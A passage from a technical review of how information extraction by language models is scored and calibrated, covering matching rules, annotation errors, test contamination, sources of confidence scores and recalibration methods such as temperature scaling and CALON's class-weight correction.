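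Li and Zhu also checked whether the replies followed the instructions to extract strictly from the input and use only the permitted labels. Between 82% and 89% of the sampled replies did. From this they infer that stray labels do not explain the gap between ChatGPT and the fine-tuned models. The inference is mostly convincing, since ChatGPT was 48 points behind BERT on the disease codes, where 18% of replies broke the instructions.

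In the medical repeat, experts reviewed 200 samples for each task and rated two kinds of explanation. For single items, they again rated only the reasons for correct extractions, and accepted 88% to 95% of them. They also rated one overall explanation per input, which covered everything the model had extracted, right or wrong. They accepted 76% to 81% of these, 11 to 16 points less on every dataset. This gap would be expected if rating only correct extractions inflates the scores, but it could also arise because an overall explanation is longer and has more places to go wrong. Li and Zhu mention that the model also defended its wrong extractions in a confident tone, but they did not measure how often.

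The medical repeat shares other weaknesses with the 2023 evaluation. It does not report how much the experts agreed with each other. It counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the input, as 91% to 96% did, but a match does not show that the model relied on the input. The only prompt it prints includes no request for the model's confidence or reasons, so readers cannot see how the researchers obtained them.

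The repeat applied the design to medicine but used a model of the same generation. It therefore supports the 2023 findings about early ChatGPT but doesn't show how a current model would perform. Rerunning either study in its original form is now difficult because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo. Anyone who wants to check the ratings will have to work from stored answers. Li and colleagues released their annotated test sets and code.

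## Scoring extractions against human annotations

Low accuracy accounted for most of ChatGPT's calibration error in the 2023 evaluation. Accuracy depends on the reference annotations and on the rule for matching extractions to them. Changing either can make an extraction that was scored as wrong count as correct, and high confidence in it would then be justified.

In the Tarnwick example, the model returned two exact matches, one wrong item and "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines". Suppose it gave each of the four a confidence of 90%.

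| Matching rule | Correct items | Precision | Recall | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| One boundary difference allowed | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Both rows have the same output and differ only in the verdict on "ferry operator". It may be reasonable to be 90% confident that the sentence names a company called Tarnwick Lines, but that confidence may be far too high for the claim that the annotator started the name at "ferry". Unless the prompt explains the matching rule, nobody can tell which claim the number refers to.

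### GPT-4 on 14 sub-tasks

In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Ridong Han, Chaohao Yang and colleagues measured how much the matching rule matters. Their first version, from 2023, tested ChatGPT. The revision compares GPT-4, in a version from January 2024, with the older GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets and 14 sub-tasks, which cover entities, relations, events, and opinions in reviews. Every prompt contained an instruction, the allowed labels and an output format. Few-shot prompts added five worked examples, and chain-of-thought prompts also explained the reasoning behind each example. These are some of GPT-4's F1 scores under exact match, in percent:

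| Sub-task | Dataset | Best trained system | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about a given feature | Laptop reviews | 76.8 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2003 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| The same, with names inside names | ACE05 | 87.5 | 24.7 | 44.7 | 41.5 |
| Relation classification | SemEval-2010 | 91.3 | 44.8 | 45.0 | – |
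| Relation extraction | CoNLL-2004 | 78.8 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 35.9 |
| Event detection | ACE05 | 77.1 | 41.6 | 47.3 | 27.4 |
| Event extraction | ACE05 | 57.3 | 3.7 | 25.5 | – |

GPT-4 beat the trained systems only at judging sentiment, where the reviewer's topic was already marked and the model chose from three answers. Without examples, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in 36 of 48 comparisons. Examples usually helped, but adding explanations to them often did not, and in event detection the explanations lowered the score by 20 points.

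The F1 of 3.7 for event extraction is partly due to the prompt. The scoring program could not fully read about 12% of the replies because of their format. F1 rose to 17.1 when Han and colleagues removed their definitions of "trigger" and "argument" from the prompt, and to 20.5 when they kept the definitions but told the model to check first which event types were present. A single zero-shot score is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4 could do this task.

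### The soft-matching rule

While reading the replies, Han and colleagues noticed many near misses, such as "The University of Michigan" where the annotators had marked "University of Michigan". They wrote a softer rule for comparing phrases:

1. Compute the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the extracted phrase and each annotated phrase in the sentence.
2. Pick the annotated phrase with the highest similarity.
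3. Check whether one of the two phrases contains the other.
4. If so, and if the similarity is above 0.5, count the extraction as a match.

The similarity comes from a standard Python function, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total number of characters in both phrases. If a phrase of s characters is contained in a phrase of l characters, this gives 2s / (s + l), which is above 0.5 whenever l is less than 3s. So a phrase that contains the reference can be almost three times as long and still pass. "Ferry operator Tarnwick Lines" has 29 characters and "Tarnwick Lines" has 14, so their similarity is 28/43 = 0.65, and the rule gives the 0.86 in the table above.

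For GPT-4 without examples, the change had these effects on F1:

| Sub-task | Dataset | Exact match | Soft match | Best trained system, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2003 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 94.6 |
| The same, with names inside names | ACE05 | 24.7 | 33.5 | 87.5 |
| Relation extraction | CoNLL-2004 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Event detection | ACE05 | 41.6 | 45.9 | 77.1 |
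| Argument extraction | ACE05 | 29.4 | 41.2 | 73.5 |
| Opinions about a given feature | Laptop reviews | 56.6 | 73.1 | 82.2 |

Accepting answers with slightly different span boundaries raised GPT-4's scores by 2.0 to 16.5 points across 12 sub-tasks. Boundary differences account for nearly two thirds of its gap to the trained system on opinion extraction, where it's often unclear whether "super" belongs to "super fast", but less than a tenth of the gap on CoNLL-2003. This comparison favours GPT-4, because the trained systems were still scored by exact match.

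The rule counts characters and ignores meaning, so it can accept wrong answers and reject acceptable ones. Han and colleagues, who devised the rule, list "Western Australia" for "Australia" as a reasonable near miss. It passes with a similarity of 0.69, although a state is not the country. They also list "move toward war" for "war", which the rule rejects because the similarity is only 0.33.

### Seven types of error

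Han and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's zero-shot errors on four datasets into seven types. The last four columns give each type's share of the errors, in percent.

| Error type | What the model did | Laptop reviews | CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2004 | ACE05 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing span | left out an annotated phrase | 16 | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| Missing type | found the phrase but not its annotated type | 15 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
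| Unmentioned span | returned a phrase that is not in the text | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Unannotated span | returned a phrase that annotators had not marked | 48 | 12 | 34 | 39 |
| Incorrect span offsets | got the boundaries wrong | 12 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Undefined type | used a type outside the list | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Incorrect type | chose the wrong type from the list | 6 | 25 | 3 | 4 |

Missing and unannotated spans made up 65% of the errors on the reviews, 87% on CoNLL-2004 and 85% on the events. They made up only 34% on CoNLL-2003, where 55% of the errors involved types. Most of these type errors were counted twice, once for the missing annotated type and once for the wrong type given instead. Soft matching loosens the boundary rule but still counts a wrong type as an error, which explains why it raised scores so little on that dataset. Invented phrases were rare on every dataset.

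Han and colleagues classified none of the relation errors on CoNLL-2004 as incorrect offsets, yet soft matching raised the score by 8.2 points. They probably counted a boundary difference in that task as one missing span plus one unannotated span, which would inflate both categories.

Annotated spans that the model misses do not affect the expected calibration error (ECE). But a span that the model extracts and the annotators did not mark counts as an error at whatever confidence the model gave it, even if it is correct and the annotators overlooked it. Han and colleagues saw the large number of these unannotated spans as a reason to doubt the annotations, but did not count how many were correct.

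### Having people judge the errors again

In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, a 2022 model) 12 worked examples, scored its output by exact match against the human annotations, and paid crowd workers to review the supposed errors. In a dataset of drug side effects, the workers accepted 108 of 209 supposed false positives as correct. In CoNLL-2004, a set of news sentences with five relation types, they accepted 92 of 183. They also judged that about a third of the supposed omissions in each dataset were not real omissions.

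One medical sentence describes severe dyspnea (shortness of breath) after an injection of goserelin acetate, and says the doctors considered the dyspnea a flare-up. The reference annotation lists "flare" as the side effect, while the model extracted "severe dyspnea". For a newspaper sentence, the reference annotation records that Texas contains Waco but leaves out Crawford, a Texas city named in the same sentence.

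GPT-3's precision on CoNLL-2004 was 78.3% after the workers' review. If that figure and the counts of correct extractions come from the same outputs, GPT-3 made about 420 extractions, of which 237 were correct under exact match and 329 after the review. Its precision under exact match would then have been 56%. A model with a mean confidence of 80% would look well calibrated on average by the workers' verdicts, but overconfident by 24 points under exact match.

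But the workers reviewed only the supposed errors, so their verdicts could only raise the score. A fair review would have included exact matches too, since a faulty reference can also make a wrong answer look right. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the correction only for the large models, so the older trained systems in their comparison were probably still scored by exact match, which makes GPT-3's narrow lead on CoNLL-2004 (an F1 of 76.5 against 75.4) hard to trust.

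In tests by Han and colleagues on the same dataset, GPT-4 with five examples scored 37.3, less than half the score of the older and weaker GPT-3. They suggest that the scores differ because they gave the model fewer examples. The scoring method also differed, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

### Errors in the reference annotations

TACRED, the dataset on which ChatGPT trailed BERT by more than 50 points in 2023, has about 106,000 sentences. For each sentence, crowd workers chose one of 42 labels for the relation between two marked phrases. The dataset's creators checked 300 random examples and found 93.3% of the labels correct.

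In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 relation classifiers and had trained annotators review the test examples that at least half of the classifiers got wrong. The annotators changed 49.9% of these labels, compared with 8.9% in a control group of examples that most classifiers got right. One faulty label gave Havana as a man's city of residence because the police had arrested him at its airport. On the revised test set, mean F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The 49.9% applies only to the hardest examples, and the method tends to overlook cases where the original crowd workers and the classifiers made the same mistake.

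For *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. They judged 23.9% of the original labels incorrect, and F1 was an average of 14.3 points higher on the new version. They also changed some definitions, such as broadening "city of headquarters" to any city where the organization has a branch, so part of the F1 gain comes from a redefined and possibly easier task. Even adding the full 14.3 points to ChatGPT's score would close less than a third of its gap to BERT, and cleaner labels would presumably have raised BERT's score too.

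Label errors matter more for CoNLL-2003, where the best F1 scores were already near 94. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) changed 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. The researchers then examined 100 supposed errors by a fine-tuned tagger on the original data and found that the tagger had been right in 47% of them. For a tagger trained and tested on the cleaned data, the share was 6%, and F1 rose from 93.9 to 97.0. The researchers did some of the annotation and also judged the errors, so they were partly checking their own work.

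People who correct the same dataset sometimes disagree on the right labels. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, compared two corrected versions of the CoNLL-2003 test set and found 276 words with different labels. They preferred one version in 69% of cases, the other in 27%, and neither in the rest. A third version had also changed the guidelines. Under the original rules, "Japan" as a football team's name is a location, whereas a local club named after its city is an organization. The third version makes both organizations, so a model that labels the team "Japan" a location is correct under the original rules but wrong under the new ones.

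The effect on calibration is easy to estimate. Suppose a share a of a model's extractions is truly correct and its mean confidence is also a. Suppose too that the reference is faulty for a share e of those correct extractions, and never agrees with a wrong one. The measured accuracy is then a(1 − e), and because ECE is at least the gap between accuracy and mean confidence,

ECE ≥ a − a(1 − e) = ae

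With a = 0.95 and e = 0.07, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of at least 0.067 and appear overconfident. Label noise of this size is too small to explain ChatGPT's ECE of 0.46 on SemEval, but it matters a great deal when researchers compare two good models.

### Guidelines missing from the prompt

Fine-tuned models learn the annotators' habits, including odd ones, from the training labels. Rueda and colleagues describe 41 test cases from sports schedules, such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", in which the second team is labeled "location". The training data are labeled the same way, so a fine-tuned tagger can learn the convention. A prompted model can't infer it from the words "location" and "organization" alone. If the model labels Buffalo an organization, as most people would, the answer counts as an error.

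Putting the annotation guidelines into the prompt improved entity extraction only slightly in *How well ChatGPT understand Malaysian English?* (Chanthran, Soon and colleagues, 2023), which tested 18 prompt settings on 195 news articles using the ChatGPT website. Guidelines helped in every comparison that did not also involve repeated sampling, and some names of courts and funds appeared in the output only after the guidelines were added. But the F1 scores of all the settings were within about 0.01 of their average, 0.488.

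The best setting reached an F1 of 0.497. The human annotators reached an F1 of 0.81 against each other, which is a more realistic target than 1. Part of the remaining gap again comes from annotation conventions. The dataset treats "Tan Sri", a Malaysian honorific, as a title separate from the name, and Chanthran and colleagues found that honorifics caused many of the errors in personal names.

When Han and colleagues removed the short definitions of terms and labels from their prompts, GPT-4's F1 rose in six of the 12 sub-tasks they tested. They suspect that longer prompts were harder for the model to follow.

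The label list can also cause errors. *GenRES* (2024) describes a model that had to choose from a fixed set of relations and picked "place founded" for Peter Munk and Toronto, although the text did not support it. *GenRES* also warns that human relation labels are sometimes unreliable, and that a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong label.

### Test data seen in training

Strict matching, faulty references and missing guidelines mostly make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better. The standard test sets have circulated for many years, so a language model may have seen the sentences, and perhaps the labels, during training.

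Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on 200 Reuters headlines from June 2023, well after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and had people judge the extracted relations. GPT-3's precision fell from 78.3% on CoNLL-2004 to 62.0% on the headlines. The precision of Flan-T5, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned, fell from 81.2% to 74.7%.

The experiment could not establish whether leaked test data or the different kind of text caused the drop. Flan-T5 lost 6.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the headlines were and would leave about ten points of GPT-3's loss to explain. But new text may affect the two models differently, and Flan-T5 may also have been trained on the test data. The experiment is a good reason to test on recent documents, but it is weak evidence of how much leaked test data inflates scores.

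A model that has memorized test-set answers could appear well calibrated because it would be both confident and correct on them. The same level of confidence could be far too high on documents it has never seen.

### The case for strict scoring

Many extractions go straight into a database, where a near miss can be as useless as a wrong answer. A program that searches a company register for "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines" will find nothing if the company is listed as "Tarnwick Lines". In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, the reference annotation is that Charles J. Guiteau killed President James A. Garfield, and the model returned that Garfield was "Shot_By" Guiteau. A reader would accept this answer, but a database limited to five relation types would have no category for "Shot_By".

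Lenient scoring can also hide errors. A rule that accepts "Western Australia" for "Australia" will raise the scores of a system that often confuses regions with countries, and a human or model judge might overlook the same mistake. Scores from judges are also harder to reproduce, since another judge can score the same output differently.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scoring rule for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, and amounts may differ by 0.1%. For names and free text, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judges whether two values mean the same thing, so "ABC Corp" can match "ABC Corporation". This seems the best option, because the harm from a small deviation depends on what the field is for. However, the reliability of the scores for names and free text depends on how accurately the model judges matches.

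### Current models and their matching rules

Recent benchmarks for entities and relations still rely on exact match. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CALON, a small trained extractor that accepts new types without further training. On CrossNER, which covers five subject areas, CALON's average F1 for entities was 67.8, and the other extractors scored between 48.5 and 67.6. On a dataset of scientific measurements, CALON scored highest with only 30.6. It also scored highest on every relation benchmark in the paper. The comparison did not include frontier chat models.

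Wang and colleagues handle missing annotations more carefully than most evaluations do. One of their training sources marks only one event per passage, so a passage may contain others. They label the unmarked event types there "unknown" and leave them out of the training decision. Evaluators could likewise exclude unmarked items when they count false positives, for instance where annotators marked only a document's main entities.

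For structured records, the unit of scoring matters as much as the rule for matching values. If a model gets each field right 95% of the time, independently, it fills in a 13-field record perfectly about half the time and a 369-field record practically never. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which compares 22 open models on 995 manually verified samples, is therefore useful because it measures errors both at the character level and for whole documents.

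Tests by Ferguson and colleagues show how much the unit of scoring can matter. They gave 35 PDF documents to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for records in JSON, a standard data format. Only 4.6% of the fields passed, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 6.9%. Almost half of the outputs were invalid, and an invalid output scored zero on every field. Financial reports with 369 fields each made up 84% of all fields, and no model produced a valid file for any of these reports. A trailing comma caused 20 of those 42 failures, and a simple repair program could often have removed it.

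The models did much better on credit agreements, which had 13 fields each. The four models that could open these long files got between 81% and 87% of the fields right, while the two Claude models scored zero because of a 100-page limit. Ferguson and colleagues put accuracy within valid outputs at 72.9%, but their own counts give 45%, with 844 of 1,874 fields passing. The two percentages must have been counted in different ways.

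A second benchmark with the same name has a stricter scoring rule and far higher scores. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. They standardize dates and spacing, pair up the records in a list regardless of order, and require an exact match for nearly all values. They allow no tolerance on numbers and use no model as judge. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached an F1 of 93.6%. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored highest, at 95.6%, but the company that makes it also built the benchmark.

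These F1 scores are not comparable with those on CoNLL-2003, because Zhang and colleagues also give credit for correctly leaving a field blank. For the real documents, they used a value as the reference if several extraction systems agreed on it, and a reviewer settled the disagreements. If all those systems made the same error, it would become the reference, and a system that extracted the correct value would lose points.

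Document length affected scores the most. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models often truncated long lists, even though they did well on short documents.

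## Comparing sources of confidence

A calibration result depends on the source of the confidence scores, as well as on the matching rule and the reference annotations. Scores can come from the model's own statements, token probabilities, repeated runs or a trained extractor's classes, and the same answers can look well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on which source is used.

### Obtaining a score

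Stated confidence takes one extra line in the prompt, such as a request for a number from 0 to 100 beside each item. It works with any model, but models tend to repeat a few high numbers. One variant recovers finer values from the probabilities behind the number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's confidence starts with "0." and a program reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d. The score is

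c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over the digits 0 to 9

If the model gives 60% probability to the digit 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, the score is 0.88, but a reader would see only "0.9".

Token probabilities come with the output at no extra cost if the provider releases them, but many providers do not release them for some or all of their models. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google as examples.

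Resampling agreement requires several runs with some randomness in the output, and five runs cost five times as much as one. It also needs its own rule for deciding whether two answers match. If three runs return "Tarnwick Lines" and two return "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines", the agreement is 100% if the evaluator treats these as the same item and 60% if not. Some systems convert the number of matching runs into a confidence label. The system in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) assigns high confidence only if every run gives exactly the same number and the source needs no interpretation. With five runs, three or four identical answers get a medium label.

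A trained extractor computes a probability for each class it can assign, so a phrase gets one score regardless of its length. Kamsteeg and colleagues, for instance, added an output layer to RoBERTa that gives each pair of database entries a single number between 0 and 1.

### From tokens to a field

A prompted model produces a probability for every token, and someone has to combine these into a score for the field. Suppose a model fills in two fields from the Tarnwick sentence. It gets the place right but adds "ferry operator" to the employer's name. With invented probabilities, three common rules give these scores:

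| Field | Token probabilities | Product | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (wrong) | ferry 0.60, operator 0.99, Tarn 0.99, wick 0.99, Lines 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Place (right) | Aar 0.80, hus 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this value, given the text before it. In the employer field, the model was unsure only about where the name starts. Once it had written "ferry", the other four tokens were almost certain. Those four tokens raise the average enough to rank the wrong employer slightly above the correct place. The product and the minimum both rank the correct place higher.

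The product of the token probabilities falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token value scores 0.90, a five-token value 0.77 and a 20-token address 0.36. Part of this drop is justified because a long value has more places to go wrong, but the score can also be too low because the model divides its probability among wordings that mean the same thing, such as two ways of writing a date.

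According to Goh and Mueller, most people offset the effect of length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. This gives the geometric mean, which is 0.90 for the employer and 0.89 for the place, so the order is still wrong. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that length still biased scores after such averaging in translation, summarization and question answering. They estimate how uncertainty changes with length and subtract that part. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns evaluators that if long answers are wrong more often, any score that falls with length will seem to predict errors.

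A study of radiology reports provides some evidence for judging an extraction by its least certain token. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, had Llama 3.3 70B extract how narrow each coronary artery was. Compared with radiologists' readings of the same reports, the model made 110 errors on 1,077 arteries. The best of the ten uncertainty measures tested was the gap between the two most probable tokens, taken at the position where that gap was smallest. Each standard deviation of added uncertainty on this measure was associated with 4.15 times the odds of an error, after adjusting for disease severity and the artery involved. The ratio was 1.62 for the model's self-rated confidence and 1.29 for perplexity, which averages over the tokens.

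Even so, the smallest gap was a weak signal by itself, with an AUROC of 0.58. Adding it to the clinical information raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.862. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues chose it as the best of ten measures on the same data, so these figures slightly overstate how well it works.

The rule for combining token probabilities into one score can affect calibration far more than ranking. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) scored answers from the small model Llama-3.2-1B on several benchmarks. On one of them, the probability of the whole answer had an ECE of 29%, compared with 64% for a score based on perplexity, but the AUROCs were almost the same, at 62% and 63%. A claim that token probabilities are badly calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the combining rule.

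### Tokens, fields, records and candidates

Calibration also depends on whether it is measured by field or by record. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every field in a set of 13-field records and gets 95% of the fields right. It is perfectly calibrated by field. But if errors are independent, only 51% of the records are entirely correct. Averaging the field confidences would therefore overstate the probability that a record is entirely correct by 44 points, while multiplying them would give the right probability.

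Errors often occur together, though, for example when a scan is unreadable. In the extreme case, where a document's fields are either all right or all wrong, 95% of the records are correct. The average of the field scores then matches the record accuracy, and their product is 44 points too low. Goh and Mueller use the harmonic mean of the field scores as one ingredient of their record score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest score. For example, fields at 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03 have an ordinary mean of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.10. This helps reviewers spot records with an error, but the harmonic mean is not the probability that a record is correct.

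Averaging over tokens is even riskier, because structured output contains brackets, quotation marks and field names that the model can predict almost perfectly. The seven tokens in the Tarnwick record have an average probability of 0.91. Adding 13 formatting tokens with a probability of 1 would raise the average to 0.97 without changing either extracted value.

Evaluators must also decide whether to count every candidate the model considered or only the items it returned. This choice explains much of why two studies of trained models appear to contradict each other.

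### Class probabilities in trained extractors

Kamsteeg and colleagues measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.004 and 0.055 when RoBERTa matched database entries for products, citations, songs and companies. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) reported ECEs of 0.24 to 0.47 for GLiNER, a family of extractors that score each phrase against each requested entity type. It tested three GLiNER models small enough to run on a laptop on 300 sentences from CoNLL-2003, 300 noisy user-written texts and 93 long news articles, and every group of scores was overconfident.

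The calibration error reported for entity matching was about a tenth of that reported for GLiNER, but the two studies counted different things. Kamsteeg and colleagues counted every pair of entries, and 89% of the pairs in their product data were not matches. Chaganti counted only the phrases that GLiNER returned. A rough calculation shows the effect of this difference. RoBERTa's F1 on the product data was 90.8, and nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. If its precision and recall were about equal, about 9% of its reported matches and 1% of its reported non-matches were wrong. Weighted by the number of pairs in each group, these error rates give an ECE of about 0.02, which is what the study measured. Counting only the reported matches would give about 0.09.

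GLiNER's scores nevertheless ranked its answers well, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. The medium-sized model had the highest AUROC on the news articles, 0.86, but its ECE there was 0.45. Chaganti concludes that users should trust the order of the scores but not read them as probabilities. The generative models in the study had no built-in score, so the study cannot show whether their confidence would have been better.

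### Stated, token and resampled confidence on the same answers

Early comparisons of sources of confidence for prompted models reached different conclusions. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence.

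*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) has the most direct comparison of sources of confidence in extraction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted 267 fields from scanned invoices and got 73.4% right.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.245 | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | 0.163 | 0.692 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.075 | 0.744 |

Agreement was clearly the best calibrated. The token average was hardly better calibrated than a score of 100% for every field, which would have had an ECE of 0.266. The differences in ranking are much less certain because only 71 fields were wrong, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03.

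Kumar attributes the poor ranking to the scans. If text recognition garbles a number, the model can copy the garbled version with high probability and may well do so in every run. Kumar's system adds signals from outside the model, such as the text-recognition software's confidence and whether two differently designed prompts return the same value. A classifier trained on 40 such signals reached an AUROC of 0.928.

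Some of the improvement did not depend on outside information. A classifier using only token statistics and the type of field reached 0.880, compared with 0.705 for the plain average. Its inputs included the lowest token probability and the spread of probabilities, which the average discards. It was also trained on 1,072 labelled fields, while the three scores in the table used no labels.

No single source of confidence was best across related tasks. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), agreement had the lowest ECE of the three sources for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.27 with agreement, 0.40 with stated confidence and 0.41 with token probability. But in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on grading student answers, the lowest average ECE was 0.100, for the stated confidence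 of the open model GPT-OSS-120B. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports lower Brier scores for token probability than for stated confidence in every model tested, though GPT-4o's scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10.

Kim and Kang identify one cause of such disagreements: the text that precedes an answer when its token probability is read. They changed only this text, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question-answering datasets. The mean token score was 0.15 when answers followed the bare question and 0.73 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. The source with the better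 ECE changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

It seems best to read an answer's probabilities under the prompt that produced it, because the model might never have given that answer under a different prompt. An extraction program does this automatically if it saves the probabilities as the model writes, but not if it scores finished records later in a new prompt.

### Results for newer models

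For recent models, most evidence on these sources comes from work outside information extraction. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters whose stated confidence is nearly maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration.

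Larger models are not reliably better. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* ran each case through the models 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ECE was 0.216 for average stated confidence and 0.168 for the share of runs that gave the most common answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.284 compared with 0.304. The 95% intervals overlap heavily for both models, so the study does not show which source is better for either.

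*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested two newer models on extracting facts from 1,200 synthetic emergency-room notes. It used stated confidence for Claude Haiku 4.5 and token probabilities for Qwen3.5-9B. After recalibration, both had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002. However, the notes were cleaner than real ones, and Haiku made so few errors that even a constant high score would have looked well calibrated. The study also cannot show which source of confidence is better, because each was tested on a different model.

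Of these studies, only Kumar's uses extraction tasks to compare stated confidence, token probability and agreement. It is still unknown which of the three works best for extraction with the frontier models of late 2026.

### Recalibration by temperature scaling

A developer with some labelled examples can repair much of the miscalibration afterwards. Temperature scaling, the method from Guo and colleagues, first turns a score p into log-odds, divides these by a number T, and turns the result back into a probability:

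p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.70 becomes 0.60. The scores keep their order. Raising T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence, and lowering it below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

Kamsteeg and colleagues tried every temperature T from 0.1 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, chose the one with the lowest ECE on validation data, and applied it to the test data. ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.015 on the products and from 0.055 to 0.042 on the companies, with no change in F1. The calibration error in the worst bin on the products fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. For GLiNER, which was worse calibrated to begin with, Chaganti's scaling cut the medium model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.18 on the user-written texts and from 0.45 to 0.28 on the news articles.

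In this two-way form, scaling cannot move a score across 0.5. If the items scored at 0.9 are right only 30% of the time, even a very large T leaves them at about 0.5, still 20 points too high. Isotonic regression can move scores across 0.5 because it replaces each score with the accuracy of similarly scored items in the labelled sample, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower result. In Kumar's test, it lowered the trained classifier's ECE from 0.199 to 0.034. The AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.926 because the method gives some different scores the same value.

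### CALON and the "nothing here" class

Sometimes a developer knows the cause of the miscalibration and can correct it without labelled examples, as with CALON, the 0.6-billion-parameter extractor that Wang and colleagues presented in October 2026. For each candidate phrase, or each ordered pair of phrases, CALON divides its probability among the requested types and a "nothing here" class. Nearly all candidates belong to that class, so Wang and colleagues gave each candidate in it a weight of 0.1 to keep them from dominating the training.

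The weight biases the probabilities. Take 100 pairs of phrases that look the same to the model, of which 20 have a relation and 80 do not. The correct probability of a relation is 20%. In training, the 80 empty pairs count as only eight, so the model learns 20 / (20 + 8) = 71%. In general, if w is the weight,

learned odds of "nothing here" = w × true odds of "nothing here"

In the example, the true odds of "nothing here" are 80 to 20, or 4, and the learned odds are 0.4. The correction adds ln(10) to the model's raw score for "nothing here", which multiplies the odds by 1/w (here 10) and brings the probability of a relation back to 20%. It can move scores across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do, and it does not change the relative odds of the relation types.

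CALON returns a candidate when the total probability of the requested types passes a threshold, so that threshold has to move as well. The old threshold for relations was 0.85. After the correction, the same candidate would score 0.36. Wang and colleagues chose new thresholds to maximize F1, and in a further step they also refitted the temperature:

| Task | ECE before | ECE, corrected with new threshold | ECE, temperature also refitted | F1 before | F1 after |
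|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Relations | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Event arguments | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 35.1 | 35.2 |

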